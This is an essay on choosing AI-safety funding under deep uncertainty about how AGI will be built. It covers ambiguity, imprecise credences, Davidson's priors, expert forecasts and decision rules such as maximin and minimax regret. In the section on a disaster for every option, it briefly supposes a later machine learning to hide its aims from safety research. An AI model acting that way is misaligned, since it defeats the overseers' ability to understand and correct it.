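Someone who knows the possibilities but has no grounds for giving each a definite probability faces *ambiguity*. In the standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense if black is less likely than red, and the second if black is more likely than red, so no single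 probability for black fits both. People seem to make these choices because they prefer bets whose chances they know.

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the usual definition of *deep uncertainty* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which models describe the system, how probable the key inputs are, or how to value the outcomes. AGI easily fits this definition. But the definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so it would apply even if Yann LeCun and the scientists at Anthropic had well-founded but different credences that scaling will lead to AGI.

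Ambiguity also comes in degrees. A funder who can't choose between 10% and 40% may still be able to rule out one in a million, and either 10% or 40% would justify the data-centre scheme. Premise 2 therefore has to mean that no one can defend even a rough range. Bouchard supports it with Deutsch's point about predicting discoveries, but that point doesn't establish so strong a claim. An oncologist can't write down the formula of an undiscovered drug, but can have a sensible opinion on whether patients will take it as a pill. Similarly, someone who can't write the program for AGI can still judge whether it will need a lot of computing power.

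### Whether a number is always available

Many economists would reply that the funder already has a credence, which a bet could reveal. Suppose the funder is offered a ticket that pays $100 if a scaled-up version of today's models is the first AGI. The funder would find some amount of money exactly as good as the ticket, and if that amount is $30, the funder's credence in scaling is about 0.3. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, thought economists could treat people as having such a number for every conceivable event, so he rejected Knight's distinction.

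A second argument, from coherence, is that the prices at which a person will both buy and sell must behave like probabilities to avoid a sure loss. A funder who would pay $60 for the ticket on scaling, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if scaling does *not* get there first, will spend $120 to collect exactly $100. But this argument only requires the two credences to add up to 1, so it allows 0.3 and 0.7 as well as 0.03 and 0.97. The funder doesn't even need a single price for each ticket, because someone who buys the first ticket only below $10 and sells it only above $60 is also safe from a sure loss.

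The third argument matters most to a funder, who has to spend the money on something. Funding the data-centre scheme implies a credence above 0.05, and declining it implies a lower one. Putting everything into basic science also implies a weighting. The argument is partly right, but a choice shows only which side of a threshold the funder's credence is on, and only if the funder accepts the estimate of how much harm the scheme would prevent. A funder who doubts that estimate might decline the scheme even with a credence above 0.05.

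None of this shows that the numbers are useful. The political theorist Jon Elster granted that one could get a political scientist to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on it. Some evidence supports his doubt. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported asking people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 in two ways. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

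Experts do better than that, though not always by much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because 69 years seems a long time to adopt machines that already do every job better than people.

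Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, explains part of the difficulty. Psychologists have mostly tested people's reasoning on urns, cards and invented stories in which the probabilities are known, and have scored the answers against the rules of probability. Critics object that this assumes every real uncertainty can be reduced to such a task. Elster's Norway is a good example of an uncertainty that probably can't be reduced in this way.

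A forecaster's probabilities are informative if, over many forecasts, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus, a website that pools the public's forecasts, has a strong record of this kind on settled questions. They add that success on short-term questions doesn't guarantee success on unprecedented ones. In one forecasting tournament, domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) still disagreed widely about the dangers of AI after months of structured discussion. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, since it has never happened. We can come to trust a probability assigned to a theory of AGI only indirectly, by checking what happens over the next few years in cases where the theory and its rivals predict different things.

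### A range in place of a number

Many philosophers and statisticians think a person with poor evidence should have a *set* of credences, sometimes called imprecise probabilities. The set is like a committee in which each member has one precise credence and revises it by the usual Bayesian rule. The funder believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' credences in scaling run from 0.2 to 0.8, the funder thinks scaling is neither nearly certain nor nearly hopeless, and has no further opinion.

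Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if scaling is right as if scaling is wrong. The rule multiplies each member's odds by four. The member at 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, so its credence rises to 0.5. The member at 0.8 rises to about 0.94. The range moves up, and its width shrinks from 0.6 to 0.44.

If the funder wants to assume nothing and lets in every credence strictly between 0 and 1, the committee still has a member at every point in that range after seeing the evidence. The member now at 0.01, for example, started at about 0.0025. More evidence of the same kind doesn't change this range, because for any credence in it, some member started low enough to end up there. Complete open-mindedness therefore makes learning impossible, a problem philosophers call *inertia*.

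The problem goes away if the funder excludes the extremes. With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, five independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by four raise the lowest credence to 0.91. But excluding the extremes requires a judgement about the theory's probability, and under premise 2 nobody can make one. Members may also disagree about the strength of the evidence. If some think that an impressive new model is equally likely whether or not scaling leads to AGI, their credences don't change, and neither does the bottom of the range.

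So a range spares the funder from inventing a precise figure, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. The funder has to be willing to call some credences unreasonable. (What to do when the range includes both good and bad reasons to make a grant is a separate problem, which belongs to the rules for choosing without probabilities.)

### Estimating arrival without a theory

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI would arrive while ignoring almost everything about how it might work. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

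Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that if something has failed to happen in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year, the rule would have given AGI an absurd 50% chance in the first year of the field. Davidson therefore replaced the 2 with a larger number, X, so that the chance in the first year is 1/X and the chance after n failures is 1/(X + n). Davidson chose X by looking at other cases, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. The central choice was 300, with 100 and 1,000 as reasonable alternatives.

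Over the next m years, the yearly chances combine into a simple formula:

P(AGI within m years) = m / (X + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. The result is 8.9% if X is 100 and 1.5% if X is 1,000. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a certain amount of research effort or computing power, so that trials come faster when spending rises. After taking these versions into account, he arrived at a central estimate of 8% by 2036.

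Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, rated this the best of the models it reviewed that rely on general track records rather than on how AI works. These models tended to predict a later arrival for AGI than the detailed models did. Events since then have hardly tested the estimate, because the simple version gave a 98.4% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026.

Other forecasts have moved a long way in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. The date by which the researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The simple version of Davidson's rule has moved the other way, from a chance of 1 in 364 for 2021 to 1 in 370 for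 2027, because it adjusts only for each additional year without AGI. Davidson meant it only as a starting point, to which people would add what they know about AI. It can't help a funder choose between theories, since it contains none. It is useful mainly as a check on anyone who is ignorant about AGI yet gives a very low estimate.

### What researchers and forecasters expected

The survey result that sceptics of scaling cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The respondents know the subject, and the question covered all current approaches, including language models.

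The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, although companies build the largest models. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. For robots and other embodied AI, the figure was 31%, and AAAI warned of self-selection in those answers.

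The wording matters more than the sample. "Unlikely" can mean 5% to one person and 30% to another, so most respondents may have given scaling a chance well above the 0.05 in the data-centre example, though the result doesn't show that they did. It is also unclear whether "scaling up" includes the additions that the leading laboratories now rely on, such as tools, longer memory and much more training by trial and error. In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which suggests that many expected a real change of method.

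More recent surveys ask mainly about dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25%, and by 2050 at 50%. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

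Members of this panel have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of fifteen, so luck may have played a part, but earlier forecasters also underestimated progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and it could certainly do so by 2024.

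Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents were largely junior AI professionals who expected AGI-like systems by 2040. Their accuracy is some evidence in favor of forecasters who expect fast progress, though one year of benchmarks is a small test.

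The experts also disagree more widely than the medians show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

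### What current methods did in 2026

METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the panel's spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey had closed.

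Success at longer tasks doesn't settle Bouchard's main argument against scaling, that current methods learn far too slowly to count as general intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of practice against itself to reach the top league of the computer game StarCraft II. Bouchard allowed human professionals 23 years, a deliberate overestimate, and concluded that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. A model trained on an enormous quantity of code could finish a three-hour programming task and still learn a new job badly.

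Whether that matters depends on the funder's concerns. A machine that learns slowly during training but does most intellectual work afterwards would count as AGI on the looser definition, and the work that matters most here is AI research. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI was describing its own product, and gave no figure for how much faster the work went. Sarma and colleagues think the laboratories are best placed to measure such effects, but may be reluctant to share the results while competitors and regulators are watching.

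AI help with research matters more for estimating when AGI will arrive than for estimating how it will be built. If AI systems speed up research on language models, they could presumably also speed up work on LeCun's world models, program synthesis or the mapping of brains. A funder who thinks today's models will never become AGI should still raise their estimate of the chance of early AGI somewhat, since these models may help people find another way to build it.

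The best reason for caution about scaling is that METR's tasks are software tasks. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI may remain exceptional at some kinds of work and struggle with others, and that good results on narrow tests may not carry over to the wider world. Programming is also unusually easy to train for, because training by trial and error needs a reward, and a computer can easily supply one by checking whether a program passes its tests. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research direction is good or a policy is wise. Success at three-hour programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model could decide which research is worth doing.

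Suppose that in early 2025, after reading the AAAI survey, a funder gave a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 to the theory that current methods, scaled up and extended, will be the first to produce AGI. The successes in programming were more likely if that theory is true than if it is false. But they were fairly likely either way, because someone who thinks current methods will master only checkable tasks would also have expected many of them. Suppose the funder judges them to be two to four times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. A probability of 0.1 then rises to between 0.18 and 0.31, and a probability of 0.5 rises to between 0.67 and 0.8.

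The new range, 0.18 to 0.8, is wider than the old one because the funder is unsure about the strength of the evidence as well as about the theory, but every credence in it has gone up. Others might dispute the starting figures and the factor of two to four, which are judgements, but a funder would need a very low starting point to remain below 0.05. A credence near 1 isn't reasonable either while so much of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. The range is vague but still enough to damage premise 2. Bouchard complained that safety grants were relevant to only one pathway out of at least five, which is serious only if the pathways deserve roughly equal weight. Nearly all of the range for current methods is above an equal share, which would be at most 0.2.

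### What does not follow from ignorance

A person might fully accept premise 2 and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described people who reason that AI will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go. He was criticizing a post by Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution.

Cowen's position is more careful than Alexander's summary of it. He argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw what these would bring, and that people can't foresee the effects of AI any better. He thought destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together, so someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will get more pessimistic the longer they go on. Cowen granted that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but called this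 a distant possibility, like every other particular future, and thought people should go ahead with AI.

Alexander tried three ways of turning this into an argument for low risk. The first is that few things ever threaten to kill everyone, so without strong evidence the chance must be low. But the result depends on what AGI is compared with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, whereas by Alexander's count a more intelligent species of human ancestor arose about a dozen times, and each time it replaced the one before. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. Alexander replied that if an alien starship a hundred miles long arrived, one could list dozens of possible reasons for its visit without making it any less likely that the aliens had come to kill us. The third is that a danger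 nobody has proved should be given a probability of zero, which is how some doctors reasoned about whether the new coronavirus could spread between people.

All three replies are good, but Cowen could make a different argument that doesn't depend on the risk being low. If the results of holding AI back are as hard to foresee as the results of building it, ignorance is no reason to choose either one. To justify going ahead, Cowen has to add that earlier plunges into the unknown, such as the use of fire, turned out well on balance. That relies on a forecast from past experience, which he thinks nobody can make about AI.

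Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is no better. He proposed that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. For each of the six theories of AGI, the rule gives a 50% probability that it will be the first to succeed, and these probabilities add up to 300%.

Bouchard doesn't argue that AGI will be fine, but she may be making a related mistake that Byrnes and Mathers had both noticed: going from "nobody can know how AGI will be built" to a confident claim that it will not be built soon. She puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2032 at less than 0.1%. Davidson's rule, which assumes almost nothing, gives 7/(300 + 69 + 6), or about 1.9%, for the same seven years. Lowering that to 0.1% would take an X of about 6,900, which in 1956 would have meant giving the new field a 1.4% chance of success in its first hundred years.

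Her stricter definition of AGI accounts for some of the gap. As evidence for a low figure, she also gave the argument about slow learning and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that another expansion of the same size in the trial-and-error training of language models would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. But this is evidence about current methods. Even if it ruled them out, the combined chance of every other theory, including those nobody has thought of, would have to be less than 0.1%. And if Bouchard allowed a 1% chance that she is wrong about current methods and that they reach AGI by 2032, that alone would be ten times her total. Her fifth premise, that little is lost by waiting, relies on early AGI being very unlikely, and if premise 2 is true, she has no way to show that it is.

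## Choosing without probabilities

A funder who accepts premise 2 and won't defend even a rough range of credences still has to decide what to fund. Around 1950, several statisticians and economists proposed rules for making such decisions. The rules require a list of possible states and a value for each outcome, but no probabilities, and the funder doesn't have to decide which theory of AGI is right. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) recommends this approach for public policy. He argues that a government can choose sensibly among policies without accepting any one of several theories that fit the evidence equally well. In his view, researchers too often commit to one theory because their colleagues and the public reward firm conclusions.

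### Four options in three futures

The table gives imaginary payoffs for four ways of spending the same amount of money. Higher numbers are better.

| Option | Current methods reach AGI | A new design arrives suddenly | Brain emulation arrives slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety research on current models | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B: measures not tied to a design | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| C: basic science of intelligence | 1 | 6 | 5 |
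| D: another cause | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Option A is excellent if current methods succeed and nearly useless otherwise, which is roughly Bouchard's view of today's safety grants. Basic science has the opposite pattern. Option B helps somewhat in every future, and Option D, which might be malaria nets, does the same amount of good in all three futures. The funder can't reject any option without further analysis, because no option is at least as good as another in every future.

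### The worst outcome and the best

*Maximin*, the statistician Abraham Wald's rule, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 0 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D, so under maximin the funder would choose D and spend nothing on AGI. Yet Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts maximin among the formal expressions of precaution.

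Maximin's appeal is that it picks the option with the highest guaranteed payoff, which here is D, with 4. That is a good reason to choose D if the funder couldn't bear to get less than 4 and has little use for more. But maximin ignores everything except each option's worst outcome, so it would still pick D if A's payoff under current methods were a million instead of 10. Such caution makes sense in a game against an opponent who sees the funder's choice and then picks the most damaging state, but no such opponent determines which theory of AGI is true.

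Maximin can also make evidence irrelevant. Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well off everyone is under the present policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and learns from a vote how many people would be better off under a new one. The vote doesn't show the size of anyone's gain or loss, so the gains might be tiny and the losses large. Maximin therefore keeps the present policy even if 99% of people vote for the change. Likewise, maximin would choose D as long as slow brain emulation remained possible, however strongly new results favoured current methods.

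In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With equal weights, A scores 5, B 4.5, C 3.5 and D 4, so the funder picks A. A more optimistic funder gives the best outcome more weight. D scores highest if that weight is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 3/7, and A if it is higher.

Hurwicz's rule lets a large possible gain count without requiring a probability for it. Its weakness is that it ignores everything between an option's best and worst outcomes. For example, given a hundred theories of AGI, one grant might have a value of 1 under ninety-nine of them and 0 under the last, while a second has a value of 1 under the last and 0 under all the others. The two grants have the same best and worst outcomes, so Hurwicz's rule ranks them equally, whatever weight it gives to the best outcome.

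Hurwicz had an argument for this seemingly absurd result. Someone who knows nothing has no reason to think that ninety-nine theories together are more probable than one, since somebody could have described the ninety-nine as a single theory. Richard Pettigrew gives a simple version of Hurwicz's proof in *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). If someone's preferences don't depend on how finely they divide the states or on which state brings which payoff, and also meet a few other mild conditions, then those preferences depend only on the best and worst outcomes. A commenter on the post drew the natural lesson that without probabilities there is no principled way to weigh the cases in the middle.

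### Equal weights

The oldest rule, which goes back to Laplace, is to treat all the states as equally probable and choose the option with the highest expected value. The averages are 3.67 for A, 4.67 for B, and 4 for both C and D, so the choice is B. This rule takes every outcome into account, and it seems fair to treat states alike when there is no reason to favour any of them.

The result depends on how the funder divides up the theories, even when the funder has learned nothing new about AGI. Suppose the funder splits the first state in two, according to whether the first AGI has a longer memory than today's models, and the payoffs are the same either way. There are now four equally weighted states, and the averages become 5.25 for A, 5 for B, 3.25 for C and 4 for D, so A wins. If the funder instead splits the third state in three, according to whether a company, a university or a government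 builds the first emulation, the averages are 2.2 for A, 4 for B, 4.4 for C and 4 for D, so C wins.

The economist Eric Maskin (1979) observed that many different lists of states could describe the same world. Grouping theories with the same payoffs into one state would undo both of the splits above. But the states would then depend on which options are available, so adding an option could split a state and change how the old options compare.

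To avoid this, Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, considers separating two states whenever some possible option would have different outcomes in them, even if nobody can choose that option now. He concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of states. For example, a bet on who builds the first emulation would split the third state again.

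### Regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret* in 1951. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option for that state. If current methods reach AGI, the best option, A, yields 10 and B yields 6, so a funder who chose B has a regret of 4. The rule picks the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

| Option | Current methods | New design | Slow emulation | Largest regret |
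|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| D | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Minimax regret selects B, and a funder who chooses B will never end up more than 4 short of the best available result. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) defends using minimax regret to choose medical treatments because a treatment rule with a small largest regret is close to the best one whatever the truth is. Evidence can also change the choice under minimax regret in cases where it can't under maximin. In Manski's voting example, minimax regret selects the new policy if the share of people who prefer it is greater than the average welfare under the present policy. If that average is 0.6, a 70% vote for the new policy is enough.

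The rule also often favours splitting money between options. If each payoff is proportional to the amount spent, putting two sevenths of the money into A and the rest into B gives a largest regret of about 2.9, lower than for any single option.

Under this rule, an option the funder rejects can change which one they choose. Suppose somebody proposes E, an all-or-nothing bet on current models that yields 12 in the first state and 0 in the other two. The best result in the first state is now 12, so B's largest regret rises to 6. A's stays at 5, and E's is 6. The funder, who would have chosen B, now chooses A because of a proposal they reject. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats this as a well-known property of the rule. A funder should be uneasy about a rule that lets an applicant help one proposal by submitting a riskier one, though a defender can say that regret is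 about missed opportunities, so the opportunities ought to matter.

### Why no rule is fully satisfactory

*Games Against Nature* (John Milnor, 1951) compares rules of this kind by listing conditions that a good rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. All four rules meet most of the conditions, such as preferring an option that is better in every state, but each fails at least one.

| Rule | Choice in the example | Condition it breaks |
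|---|---|---|
| Maximin | D | Adding the same amount to every option in one state shouldn't change the ranking |
| Hurwicz, equal weight on best and worst | A | The same condition; also, a coin toss between two equally good options shouldn't be worse than either |
| Equal weights | B | Splitting a state into two identical ones shouldn't change the ranking |
| Minimax regret | B | Adding an option shouldn't change how the others compare |

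Maximin breaks the first condition. Suppose that slow brain emulation would bring everyone an extra benefit of 5, whatever the funder had done. The third column becomes 5, 8, 10 and 9. The worst outcomes are now 1 for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D, so maximin switches from D to B. Hurwicz's rule no longer picks A and instead ranks B and D joint first. The funder can't influence the extra benefit, so it seems irrelevant to which grant to make.

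Milnor also proved that no better rule can pass every test. Equal weighting is the only rule that ranks all the options consistently, ignores the labels on states and options, ranks an option higher if it is better in every state, ignores benefits like the one just described, and keeps the same ranking of existing options when others are added. But its ranking depends on how the states are divided.

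Gustafsson reaches a similar result with a shorter argument that doesn't use the condition about added benefits. Suppose there are two states and two grants. The first grant yields 2 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the second grant yields 1 and 2. With no reason to think either state more probable, the funder should find the grants equally good. Splitting the second state into two identical ones changes the yields to 2, 1, 1 for the first grant and 1, 2, 2 for the second. If splitting makes no difference, the grants are still equally good.

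A third grant pays 2, 2, 1. These are the second grant's payoffs with two states swapped, so the second and third grants are equally good as well. It follows that the first and third are equally good. But the third pays at least as much as the first in every state, and more in one, so it is plainly better.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide the states, and that equal weighting is no worse than the others in this respect. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid this dependence, but they have serious drawbacks. Maximin, for instance, ranks a grant that pays 0 or 1, depending on the state, as equal to one that pays 0 or 9. Ties can be broken by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst and so on, but this makes the division of states matter again.

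Taking a majority vote among the rules can also fail to settle a funder's choice. For example, three grants might pay 2, 12, and −3; 5, 5, and −1; and 0, 10, and −2 across the same three scenarios. Suppose the vote is among maximin, equal weighting, and Hurwicz's rule with a quarter of the weight on the best outcome. Two of the three rules rank the first grant above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first, so no grant wins against both of the others.

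### A disaster for every option

Bouchard's fourth premise is that a measure built on the wrong theory may make things worse. Suppose the funder therefore adds four theories to the original table, one for each option. Under each theory, the corresponding option yields −100 and the other three yield 0. Perhaps a later machine learns how to hide its aims from safety research done on current models, or somebody reckless gets a dangerous design from basic science. Even money spent on malaria nets might lead to catastrophe through some long chain of events.

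Every option now has a worst outcome of −100 and a largest regret of 100, so maximin and minimax regret both rank all the options equally and don't help the funder choose. Breaking the ties by the next-worst outcomes would make D the maximin choice again. But D would fall to last if someone scored its disaster at −101, slightly worse than the others, so the choice would depend on a one-unit difference in a made-up number.

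Hurwicz's rule still picks A, because the options now share the same worst outcome and only their best outcomes affect the ranking. Equal weighting still picks B, since each option loses the same 100, but it ranks B last if the funder lists two versions of B's disaster separately.

For maximin and minimax regret, this supports Bouchard's view that precaution fails when the list of theories is open. But the two rules also give no guidance about basic science, so they don't support her advice.

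A funder could refuse to count the four disasters as possibilities, or could count them only partly. Dominitz and Manski (2026) develop the second approach in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the state is impossible, whereas the usual theory either includes a state or leaves it out. Unlike credences, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a funder can lower one without raising the others.

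The funder then multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership before finding the largest. If the three original states have a degree of 1 and the disasters have a degree of 0.02, each disaster has a weighted regret of 100 × 0.02 = 2. That is less than B's earlier regret of 4, so B wins again. It wins outright as long as the disasters' degree is below 0.05.

Dominitz and Manski show that weighted regret and weighted expected value always pass their three tests of reasonable behaviour, but weighted maximin often doesn't. In the table without the disasters, giving slow emulation a degree of only 0.1 shrinks its payoffs to 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, which become most of the options' worst outcomes. Maximin then picks C, the best option if emulation arrives slowly. If the funder comes to take slow emulation more seriously and regards it as fully possible, maximin goes back to D, even though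 C is still the best option for that state.

Dominitz and Manski also include a catch-all, and ask the decision maker to limit how well or badly each option could do if an unlisted theory is true. A funder who judged that every option would then fall less than 5 short of the best could still choose B by minimax regret. This helps only if the funder can defend that limit, which rules out a disaster of −100. Degrees of membership need defending too, since Dominitz and Manski say that choosing them is a subjective task. Someone who can't defend a credence of 0.02 in a disaster may find a degree of membership of 0.02 no easier to defend.

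### What a range of credences adds

Most funders are not totally ignorant, since the evidence on current methods supports at least a rough range of credences. Let p be the funder's credence in the first state of the original table, and suppose for now that the other two states share the rest equally. The expected values are:

- A: 0.5 + 9.5p
- B: 4 + 2p
- C: 5.5 − 4.5p
- D: 4

C is best if p is below about 0.23, B is best from there to about 0.47, and A is best above that. The funder therefore doesn't need an exact figure for p. Judging that it is between 0.25 and 0.45, for example, is enough to choose B.

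Suppose the funder can say only that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. B beats D throughout this range, so the funder can reject D, which maximin had picked. A rule called *E-admissibility* permits only the options that are best for some value of p in the range, which here are A, B and C. It leaves the choice among them open.

A more cautious rule picks the option whose lowest expected value over the range is highest. The lowest values are 2.4 for A, 4.4 for B, 2.35 for C and 4 for D, so it picks B. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers who plan the actions of robots often use the same rule when they know the relevant probabilities only roughly. Both rules give the same results with the wider range of 0.18 to 0.8 that the evidence on programming suggested.

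The cautious rule gives a definite answer, but it can be too cautious. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares rules on six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. The cautious rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Of the other bets, one pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. Someone who chooses between these two at random, taking the first with a chance of one in five, can expect 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is better than a sure 2.35. E-admissibility rejects the sure 2.35 because no single probability of heads makes it the best bet.

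A third rule, *maximality*, rejects an option only if some other single option beats it at every credence in the range, so it keeps the sure 2.35. E-admissibility is the better guide here for a funder who can divide a budget, because they can usually put together the mixture that does better. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all of these rules reject an option if another has a higher expected value at every credence in the set, and that all reduce to ordinary expected value if the set contains only one credence.

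E-admissibility doesn't require the funder to assume more than it knows, but it leaves three permissible options and no way to choose among them. Tossing a coin to choose between A and C would be a mistake, because B is better in every state. The coin toss has expected payoffs of 5.5, 3.5 and 2.5 in the three states, while B has payoffs of 6, 5 and 3.

The same thing happens without a coin if the funder pays for A one year and C the next. Assuming the payoffs add up, the totals are 11, 7 and 5, compared with 12, 10 and 6 for funding B twice. Each year's choice was permissible, but together they were worse under every theory on the list.

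In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) find that this problem is common. When the popular rules for sets of credences leave several options open, picking among them at random is often impermissible by the rules' own standards. The rules often require a person to coordinate choices across different decisions as an expected-value maximiser would. A funder may therefore have to act over the years as though p were a single number, even if the evidence supports only a range.

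The results for the range from 0.2 to 0.7 also depend on splitting the remaining credence equally between a sudden new design and slow emulation, which is equal weighting on a smaller scale. If the funder allows any split, D can again have the highest expected value. For example, with p at 0.3 and all the remaining credence on slow emulation, the expected values are 3 for A, 3.9 for B, 3.8 for C and 4 for D. A funder following the cautious rule would now choose D too, because B's lowest expected value falls to 3.6.

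A modest judgement is enough to reverse this. A funder whose credence in a sudden new design is at least 0.1 can reject D under E-admissibility, since D is then never the best option. The cautious rule requires a stronger judgement. When p is 0.2, B has a higher expected value than D only if the funder gives more than a quarter of the remaining credence to a sudden new design. The funder can make that judgement without knowing what the design would be, but needs some view on how suddenly AGI might arrive.

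## Whether precaution can cover an unlimited set of theories

Defenders of the precautionary principle think people can sometimes act without even a range of credences. They want measures against a serious threat as soon as there is some reason to believe in it, whether or not anyone can say how probable it is. The principle may suit a funder who can't attach probabilities to theories of AGI, depending on which version the funder adopts.

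### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, is more demanding. It requires precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how the activity causes the harm. The statement also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

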